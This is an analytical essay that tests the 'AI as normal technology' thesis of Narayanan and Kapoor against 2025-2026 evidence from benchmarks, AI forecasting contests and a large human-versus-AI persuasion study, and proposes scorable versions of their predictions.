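The likelihood ratio makes the dispute easier to judge. Suppose a reader thinks the fast view and the normal view are equally likely, and then a new model makes a large gain on a benchmark. (All the probabilities here are invented.) If the gain had a probability of 0.8 on the fast view and 0.7 on the normal view, the ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. Multiplying the reader's even odds by this ratio gives odds of 1.14 to 1, which raises belief in the fast view from 50% to about 53%. If the gain had a probability of only 0.3 on the normal view, the ratio would be about 2.67 and belief in the fast view would rise to about 73%.

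| Chance of the gain on the fast view | Chance on the normal view | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the fast view after a gain | Belief in the fast view after no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 53% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 | 73% | 22% |

Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that the top row is roughly right. Evidence that is likely on both views does very little to decide between them, and it isn't evasive to point this out. But when the gain arrives, a defender who says "we expected that too" is correct and still can't count it as support, because the gain was slightly more likely on the rival view.

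The middle row represents someone who would have been equally unsurprised by a gain or by none. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so that person has to give each 0.5 and can't claim to have confidently expected both. If the gain comes, it favors the fast view over theirs. A view that fits every outcome equally well therefore gains little support from being right, and it loses support relative to any rival that gave the actual outcome a higher probability.

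The last column casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that good and bad news are equally irrelevant. In the top row, a gain shifts the reader's view by 3 percentage points, while a disappointment shifts it 10 points towards the normal view. When progress is likely under both views, its absence is stronger evidence than its presence. So if these were the only two views, people who warmed to the thesis after GPT-5 had a reason to, though a modest one.

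There is at least one other view, though, which is that AI capabilities are about to stall. A reader might start by giving the fast and normal views 40% each and the stall 20%. If a disappointing release has a probability of 0.2 on the fast view, 0.3 on the normal view and 0.7 on the stall view, the reader should then give the stall about 41%, the normal view 35% and the fast view 24%. The normal view is now more probable than the fast view, but less probable than it was before the release. This is probably the best defence of what Narayanan and Kapoor told their new sympathisers. Someone who expects little change because AI has stopped improving may agree with them about 2030, but for a reason they reject.

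Small ratios also compound. Ten gains like the one in the top row would multiply the odds by about 3.8 and raise the reader's probability from 50% to 79%, if each gain were independent of the others. Successive models from the same few companies aren't independent, so the true shift would be smaller. Even so, ignoring a long run of breakthroughs is much harder to defend than ignoring one.

### What the two camps agreed about benchmarks

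The closest real counterpart to the invented 0.7 is the joint statement that both camps published in Asterisk in November 2025. The signatories agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate in the next few years, meaning that AI systems would match or beat human experts on every task in a test. They also thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single system, without tuning for each task, might saturate every capability benchmark mentioned in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They included the question-answering test Humanity's Last Exam, and said the same could be true of tests with "AGI" in their names, even the third version of ARC-AGI.

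This is good evidence that the authors didn't invent their tolerance of high scores after the scores came in. It is weaker evidence that the two camps thought those scores equally likely. "Possible" covers such a wide range of probabilities that one signatory could honestly have signed with 80% in mind and another with 20%. Saturation by the stated date would then favour the first signatory's view by four to one.

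In the same clause, Narayanan and Kapoor make a prediction that is easier to refute. They expect that for at least the next 50 years, humans will outperform the best AI systems in many jobs. An AI that outperformed people in nearly every job by 2035 would refute this, without any dispute over what "decades" meant.

### The scores of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, every leading AI system it tested scored below 1%. The highest score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

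In September, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

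The test rewards players for using fewer actions. ARC Prize set a human baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had guessed that AI systems might need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules.

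Mathematics scores rose similarly steeply. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version of the model that had disappointed people, solved six problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later OpenAI model reached 38%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the new model's score as 97.6%.

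The last of those scores comes from a revised test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), so some of the rise since GPT-5 Pro may reflect a cleaner test. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier set, which makes people suspicious. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, the opposite of what one would expect if the model had memorised the answers. With so few problems, this difference could easily be chance.

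Models are still far from saturating Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI reports 57.2% for Astra with tools, below the 65.0% it lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra has the highest FrontierMath score in the same table, but ranks last among the four models scored on Humanity's Last Exam. The date in the joint statement still leaves time for models to saturate the exam.

Few people seem to have expected the mathematics result this soon. At one point, traders in a small play-money market on Manifold, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% or more by the end of 2026. But a surprising result need not count heavily against the normal-technology thesis.

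But a surprising score favours the fast view only to the extent that it was more likely on that view. Suppose the score had a probability of 0.06 on the fast view and 0.03 on the normal view. A reader who gave the fast view a 50% chance would then move to 67%. With probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04, the reader would move only to 56%. The joint statement contains no such probabilities and doesn't mention FrontierMath. The score is a clear success for people who expected rapid gains, but without those numbers nobody can say with much confidence how strongly it favours their view over Narayanan and Kapoor's.

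### Construct validity and the moving summit

Narayanan and Kapoor discount benchmark scores as evidence about AI's effects because they question the tests' construct validity, meaning whether they measure what people use them to measure. The Knight Institute essay extends this objection from the bar exam to other legal work. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to grade because each request has a right answer. Preparing a filing is much harder to turn into a benchmark because it calls for judgment, and good lawyers can disagree about the strategy. Yet automating filings would change the profession far more than automating the sorting. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work.

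Some of their evidence is older than chatbots. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal testing, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis.

The results of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes raising the score of the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games by keeping the model's reasoning between moves and compressing its history. The model was the same both times, so the score partly measured the settings. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a related complaint from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's records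 depend on heavy prompt optimisation.

That complaint can't account for most of the improvement. Even under the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is about 125 times the best score at the launch. Since OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, a result with them on may be closer to what its customers get.

Computer security offers a cleaner example. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company was concerned that models might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a version using flaws from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39%. Narayanan and Kapoor's work gives reason to expect such a drop, though the newer flaws may also be harder. But GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 5.5% on the newer version, so the improvement between models was real. A benchmark's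 poor construct validity is not a good reason to think the progress is fake.

Users can also be dissatisfied with a very capable model. In November 2026, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's next Astra model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback was negative. This fits the normal-technology thesis better than the disappointment with GPT-5 did, because the complaint is about using the model, not its raw ability. However, this is one blogger's reading of early reactions, and companies may be able to make a model more pleasant to work with quickly.

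Narayanan and Kapoor limit their construct validity argument by saying what evidence they would accept, so they can't use it to dismiss every test. They write that the only sure method is to build the application and try it with professionals in realistic conditions. They report that, as of April 2025, such studies usually found modest benefits, with AI assisting professionals more than replacing them. If new trials found that an AI system could do most of a lawyer's job without the lawyer, Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't dismiss the result as they dismiss a bar exam score.

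This standard is reasonable but slow to apply. A proper trial takes months, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the results come out. When progress is fast, the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor trust will always lag behind the evidence they discount. In Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team also accepts that benchmark scores overstate real usefulness. They think the gap is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and they treat some benchmarks as important evidence about how close AI is to automating AI research.

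Critics also accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by deciding, whenever AI passes a test, that the test didn't matter. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by comparing researchers to mountaineers who reach what they thought was the summit, find that it is a false one, and set off for the next. For decades the field's guiding goal was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, because people assumed that any machine able to pass it could do many other things. Language models can now arguably pass it, but they only weakly meet those expectations. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we should expect researchers to keep replacing benchmarks, since it is hard to design a good test of abilities that don't exist yet.

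ARC-AGI-3 is a good case for checking whether this is an excuse. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that when the leading systems scored below 1% in March, the test's creators took it to show how far AI was from human-like adaptability. When Astra nearly saturated the test in September, ARC Prize declined to call it AGI and began considering what its next benchmarks should measure.

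That is less inconsistent than it looks, because the foundation had made clear at the launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. It is also logical to hold that an AI must pass the test to count as general but could pass it without being general. But if a low score made human-like adaptability less likely, a high score has to make it more likely, so the creators can't treat only failure as informative. The foundation accepts this, calling Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" while noting that the test's games are closed-ended and simpler than the real world.

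The same logic limits what Narayanan and Kapoor can claim. Their standard is AI's effect on work and society, and they haven't changed it by declining to treat a benchmark as a substitute. But if Astra's 99.9% is weak evidence about those effects, then so was the 0.50% in March, and their supporters were wrong to take comfort from it.

### Where fast progress does count against them

In the Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also question how quickly AI methods themselves will improve. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but they prefer to measure progress by how often new central ideas replace old ones. They think AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has dominated for most of the past decade despite well-known limitations. They cite Johan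 Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI may have the same problem.

They mention other things that might slow progress, such as the cost of computing and a decline in open sharing between companies. They also warn that what looks like the last step to AGI may turn out to be many steps. For example, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards machine intelligence in two months. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* strengthened these doubts. The authors now saw many more unsolved research problems than they had before, and they thought the AI field might be particularly bad at finding new paradigms.

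Rapid gains do test these doubts, and the gains in 2026 counted against them. Narayanan and Kapoor can't dismiss those gains by questioning the benchmarks' construct validity, because they accept that benchmarks are valuable for tracking progress in methods, though they also think benchmarks have made people overoptimistic about that progress.

Much of the improvement on tests like ARC-AGI came from letting models reason at length before answering, which OpenAI first showed with its o1 and o3 models. As of March 2026, language models without this step still did poorly even on the first ARC-AGI test. If the step counts as a new central idea, the field found and adopted one quickly, and if it is only an addition to the transformer, the field made very fast progress without replacing its central idea. Either way, crowding around popular ideas hasn't held AI back as much as the essay suggested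 it might. The essay hedged with words like "perhaps", so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. But it offered these points as reasons to expect slower progress, and those reasons now deserve less weight.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument doesn't depend on this one. But a reader who found both persuasive should now be less confident in the thesis, because one of her two reasons to expect slow effects is weaker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she had thought there was a 50% chance that methods would progress slowly, which would guarantee slow effects. If methods progressed fast, she thought there was still an 80% chance that slow adoption would make the effects slow. Her overall confidence in slow effects was therefore 50% plus 80% of the other 50%, or 90%. Once she learns that methods are progressing fast, her confidence falls to 80%, and the chance that she is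 wrong doubles from 10% to 20%.

So a breakthrough should make such a reader somewhat more sceptical, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor said in the GPT-5 passage. It would leave a reader's view unchanged only if the reader had given Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about methods no weight, or was certain that adoption would be slow regardless.

Elsewhere in the same guide, they come close to conceding this when they describe plans for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). They want it to detect when agents become capable enough for transformative effects in particular fields. They write that reaching such a threshold wouldn't always be sufficient for those effects, but would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely. Once an agent can do the work, a lack of capability can no longer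 explain why little has changed, so the barriers must account for all of it. For this to be a fair test, they would have to publish each threshold before a model crosses it and say how long they expect the barriers to hold afterward.

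## The two tasks the authors named: forecasting and persuasion

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor name two tasks at which they predict AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans". The first is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expect this prediction to hold particularly for teams of humans, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". The second is persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". Neither prediction depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, so people can check both without waiting decades.

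The two predictions are still rather loose. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that "some care is necessary to make our predictions precise", because they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses. For example, human forecasters are often badly calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen more or less often than 70% of the time, and human persuaders run out of patience. An AI system might win only because it was better calibrated or never got tired, and they don't say whether that would count. They also don't put a number on "meaningfully".

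Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will be much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded. If their predictions about forecasting and persuasion both failed, they would have less reason to be confident about control, but their case for slow economic change would be largely intact.

### Irreducible error and the Brier score

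Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. In forecasting and persuasion, they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no amount of skill can remove because the outcome depends partly on chance. They think trained humans are already close to that limit.

The usual measure of a forecaster's error is the Brier score. For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a governing party has a 70% chance of winning an election and nobody can know more than that. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the party wins and 0.49 if it loses, so over many such elections she averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. A rival who says 90% averages 0.7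 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. Better judgement could lower the rival's average by 0.04, to 0.21, which is the lowest average any forecaster can expect on these elections.

That floor applies only to a given set of information. Suppose a new kind of poll shows that half of these parties had a 90% chance and the other half had 50%. A forecaster who uses the poll averages 0.09 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, so her overall average falls to 0.17.

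The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. It argues that someone writing in 1980 would have set the limit at the level of professional pundits, in 2010 at that of single superforecasters (the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments), and in 2020 at that of unaided teams of superforecasters, and that each time better people or methods came along. The group concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since it is more plausibly near its maximum than energy generation is. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the group's argument treats human ability as a biological fact, whereas they count people's tools as part of it. They blame this misunderstanding on the gap between worldviews.

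### Can the humans lose if they may use AI?

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their forecasting prediction in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They explained that the irreducible error can change over time. Better polling lowers it, and training helps people use the extra data. Some of that training might come from research done with AI, so advances in AI could improve "both sides of the human-AI comparison we propose". They again argued that forecasting, unlike chess, gives little advantage to whoever can do the most computation, so they expect neither side to pull far ahead.

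No result had forced the authors to make this clarification. In Metaculus's most recent contest at the time, a team of professionals had beaten a team of AI systems by a wide margin. But if the clarification lets a human team consult the AI system it is competing against, hardly any result could refute the prediction. The team could copy the system's forecasts and tie, and it would lose only if it overruled the system when the system was right.

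The April 2025 wording rules this reading out because it limits the humans to "simple automated tools". A modern AI forecaster is not a simple tool. When Scott Alexander tried one for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it started three subagents and read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five minutes it gave a probability with its reasons. The September guide also describes the humans' tools as relatively simple, though it says AI will improve human forecasting in general. A critic can therefore hold Narayanan and Kapoor to the stricter comparison.

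Their essay also provides the basis for a test in which the humans use AI. The authors point out that in chess, a human paired with an AI system can hardly do better than defer to it. One could give the same forecasting questions to trained humans with simple tools, to an AI system alone, and to trained humans working with that system. If all three did about equally well, that would fit the view that people are already near the lowest achievable error. If the AI system beat the humans with simple tools and adding humans didn't improve its results, forecasting would have become like chess and the prediction would be wrong. If the AI system beat the humans but the mixed team beat both, the prediction as written would fail, but the authors' broader view, that people with AI stay ahead of AI alone, would survive.

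### How AI forecasters did in 2025 and 2026

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters. In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year.

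In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The word "likely" matters because parity here means that the difference is too small for the test to detect.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work to clients and so has a commercial interest in the answer, disputes the announcement. Its *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the human side of the comparison has not been updated since 2024. It also reports that Good Judgment has not found a language model as good as the superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits that the sample is small. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, also by Good Judgment, adds that the benchmark has only yes/no questions and doesn't capture what superforecasters gain from working in teams. On questions taken from prediction markets, it reports scores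 of about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system.

The market questions have another weakness, which the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*. Entrants are given the current market price, which summarizes what many human traders think, so an entrant that repeated the price would look like an excellent forecaster. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had beaten the price by more than luck could explain, given so many attempts. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the superforecaster median. Parity on these questions may therefore show only that the AI and human forecasters both stay close to the market price.

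A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *How well can large language models predict the future?* noted that the benchmark compares one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any particular member. That is unfair to the model if the question is whether AI beats a single person, but it is closer to the right comparison for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which mentions teams.

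#### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus runs the contest that best fits the authors' terms. It pays a small group of forecasters with strong records, called Pros, to answer some of the questions in its tournaments for AI systems, and it hides the Pros' answers from those systems. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its general community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027.

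From January to April 2026, a team of ten Pros faced the ten best bots on 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 couldn't affect which bots were selected. For yes/no questions, it used each team's median forecast. The bot team scored 1.25 points per question below the Pros, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20.03 points behind. Individually, the Pros still looked better, and nine of the ten outscored every bot.

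The summer tournament was even closer. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only four of the ten Pros outscored every bot this time.

The result that made headlines came from a different event, the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and machines. An AI system won it on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. A year earlier, a simpler bot running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come 37th of 551 in the summer cup,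 according to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*.

The cup is weaker evidence than the Pro contests because its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and they compete as individuals. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such results to exhibition matches, and its writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, so has no reason to play them down.

| Test | Human side | Result | Departure from the 2025 terms |
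|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Median of superforecasters, from 2024 | Probable parity | No teamwork; old human forecasts; market prices supplied |
| Metaculus tournaments, spring and summer 2026 | Team of ten Pros | Pros ahead by 1.25, then 0.26, neither significant | Questions range well beyond geopolitics |
| Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | Anyone who entered | AI first, second and fifth | Individuals, not all highly trained |

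Even the Pro contests depart from the terms in another way, because the "team" is a median of separate forecasts. Forecasters who argued with one another might do better. The human side may also not be purely human, since *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis.

#### What parity would mean

As of late 2026 the forecasting prediction stands, since no team of AI systems has meaningfully beaten a team of trained humans in any of these contests. But this is only weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view so far, because both views predict that AI systems should catch up with people. They differ on whether the systems should then level off, because people are already near the floor, or keep improving, because people are well above it. The contests have just reached the point where the two predictions diverge.

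They are also too small to detect a modest lead. With 99 questions, the spring result was uncertain by about 3.6 points either way, so a true AI advantage of 2 points would usually have gone undetected. Halving that uncertainty would take four times as many questions.

Averaging two teams' forecasts, however, can test the claim about irreducible error without waiting for a winner. Suppose one team says 60% and another says 80%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but the halfway forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.50 and the halfway forecast scores 0.49. The halfway forecast's score is always lower than the average by a quarter of the squared disagreement, here 0.01. So if two equally accurate teams often disagree, neither has reached the lowest error that their combined information allows. The Pros and the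 bots disagreed in the spring. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Some of the human team's error was therefore reducible, and anyone with the individual forecasts could work out how much.

After a clear AI win, a defender could try to save the prediction by pointing to two real limits on AI forecasting, long horizons and conditional questions. The cup covers only four months, and a forecaster at the start-up Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. AI systems have also been worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but that the experts he spoke to still think it worse than top superforecasters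 on conditional ones. The April 2025 essay gives elections as its example and mentions neither limit, so a defender who turned to them after losing on elections would be moving the target.

#### A forecasting prediction that could be scored

A version with numbers might be that, in every year to the end of 2028, ten trained forecasters will have a team Brier score no more than 0.01 worse than that of the ten best AI systems on at least 400 questions about elections, wars and diplomacy. The organisers would choose the AI systems beforehand, based on their performance on other questions. The forecasters could talk to one another and use search engines, spreadsheets and statistical models, but not language models. The prediction would fail if the AI team led by more than 0.01 in two successive years and the 95% interval for its lead excluded zero both times.

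The margin of 0.01 is a judgment call, set at half the gap between the superforecasters and the best model in October 2025, when people on all sides still thought the superforecasters were clearly better. At the rate of improvement ForecastBench had measured, AI systems would improve by 0.01 in seven or eight months. The prediction could fail by the end of 2028 if that trend continued straight past human level, but it would survive and deserve credit if the trend flattened out at human level.

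Organisers might struggle to enforce the ban on language models, since good forecasters now work with them and might not want to stop. They could therefore add the mixed team of humans and AI as a third group, so that the result is still informative if the strict comparison becomes artificial.

### Persuasion, and the exception for charity

Narayanan and Kapoor's persuasion prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interest, so it is much narrower than it first sounds. They think people often overlook the difference between this and changing someone's mind. Their example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested whether language models could persuade people. In some of its tests, participants gave up nothing and only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, they were asked to give up something small, such as a £20 bonus that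 would go to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

The date of this objection matters because a much larger study, with its own donation test, appeared in June 2026. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The work came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

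In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that had chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic.

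They tried hard to give the humans a chance against the AI. They picked roughly the best tenth of 1,154 ordinary people through a knockout tournament. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Nineteen professional canvassers from a fundraising firm also took part.

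| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion over control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of these leads were statistically significant. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

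The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The difference was 14.7 pence, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1.

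#### What the result refutes

The study does not refute the prediction. People lose nothing by changing their opinion on a policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor had made an exception for charitable donations more than a year earlier, in a case where the sum was twenty times larger, so they did not invent it to deal with this study. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the donation low-stakes and note that AI's persuasiveness may differ where more is at risk.

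The result does count against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had named persuasion as an area where human performance is essentially near the limit. That now looks wrong for ordinary persuasion by text, since none of the study's 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average. Perhaps the limit is much lower for persuasion against self-interest, because people guard their interests more carefully than their opinions, but that would need a separate argument now that the general claim about human limits no longer supports it.

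The source of the AI's advantage also seems to weaken their argument. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with success. The essay concedes that humans are slow but argues that speed is irrelevant to most tasks outside games, whereas here speed seems to account for most of the AI's lead.

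A defender could answer that slow typing is the sort of minor human weakness for which Narayanan and Kapoor meant to allow some slack. They also had teams and simple tools in mind, and the study gave the humans neither. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also prevented the debaters from using prepared answers. Five debaters typing at once would produce about 270 words in the time one of them produces 54, nearly as many as the AI, though they might not coordinate well enough to use them. This reply may be right, but Narayanan and Kapoor never said how much slack they would allow, so a reader can't tell whether they would have accepted a 4-point lead as meaningful if the stakes had been high enough.

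Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fading doesn't help the prediction much, though, because a fraudster needs to persuade someone only once to get their money.

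#### An ethical test of persuasion against self-interest

Experimenters can't test the prediction itself without harming participants, because the result is relevant to self-interest only if participants lose something that matters to them. Data on real fraud avoid this problem because the harm has already happened, but nobody can match the victims of AI systems with comparable victims of human swindlers or count all the failed attempts.

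Acting against one's interest is also hard to define. A person who gives in has usually come to think that she is acting sensibly. If her judgement at the end of the conversation were the standard, almost nobody would count as acting against her interest. The experimenters therefore need to set the standard before the conversation starts.

One way to do this is to pay people to refuse. A participant receives £100, about a day's pay at the £12 an hour that the persuasion study offered, and is told that she will keep it unless she presses a button during an hour's conversation. If she presses it, the money goes back to the experimenters and benefits nobody else, so she can't justify pressing it as charity. She confirms in writing beforehand that she wants to keep the money. The persuader has to get her to press the button without threatening her. Afterwards the experimenters explain the design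 and give her the £100 whatever she did, so she loses nothing, though during the conversation she believed that pressing the button would lose her the money.

This deception is milder than many psychologists have used, but an ethics committee might reasonably worry that participants would feel humiliated. The design also has scientific limits. Some people would press the button out of curiosity or to be helpful, so a control group would have to chat with a partner who never asked them to. People may also give up £100 they received an hour ago more easily than their savings. Even if AI systems did no better than humans in this experiment, they might still do better at a long romance fraud, where they could keep up friendships with thousands of people at once for months.

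#### A persuasion prediction that could be scored

With that design, the prediction could be that until the end of 2028, no AI system will get people to press the button at a rate more than 5 percentage points above that of trained human persuaders. The humans would be small teams of salespeople, negotiators and debaters, who could prepare text in advance and paste it in. The organisers would run at least 1,000 conversations for each side, with the same time limit, and register their analysis beforehand. The prediction would fail if the AI led by more than 5 points and the 95% interval for its lead excluded zero.

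If the humans succeeded with 10% of participants and the AI with 16%, groups of 1,000 would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the difference, so the test could detect the AI's 6-point lead. With a control group of another 1,000, the participants' money alone would come to £300,000, whereas the donation experiment handed out £1 at a time. This difference in cost probably helps explain why researchers have good data on whether AI can change people's opinions and persuade them to give away small sums, but much less on what Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction about.

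## An assistant that can reliably book a flight

Testing whether an AI assistant can book a flight is much easier than testing whether it can talk people out of their savings. In April 2025, the month the Knight Institute essay appeared, Narayanan agreed that success at errands like this would count against part of his view. He said so in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published by Asterisk with Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on how the world could prepare for very advanced AI.

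The speed limit is Narayanan's claim that the outside world restricts how fast AI can develop. An agent that shops or books travel will meet rare situations that its developers didn't foresee. Narayanan thinks it can learn to handle them, but will often have to learn by doing real tasks in real organisations. Developers must wait for that experience to build up, and customers may not want to put up with the agent's mistakes in the meantime.

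Narayanan told Cotra how he would respond to three developments:

- If skills learned in games carried over to open-ended tasks, or if developers built truly convincing simulations, it would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis".
- If a small team of engineers built an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell, that would be "super convincing".
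- If a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, sending emails and booking flights well enough that people wanted to use it, it would "significantly change my evaluation".

These are fair tests because passing any of them would mean that agents no longer need to learn slowly in the field. A team that made an agent reliable just by having it triple-check everything would have used computing power to avoid the limit that such learning puts on the speed of progress. Narayanan was willing to ignore the expense because he doesn't expect cost barriers to last.

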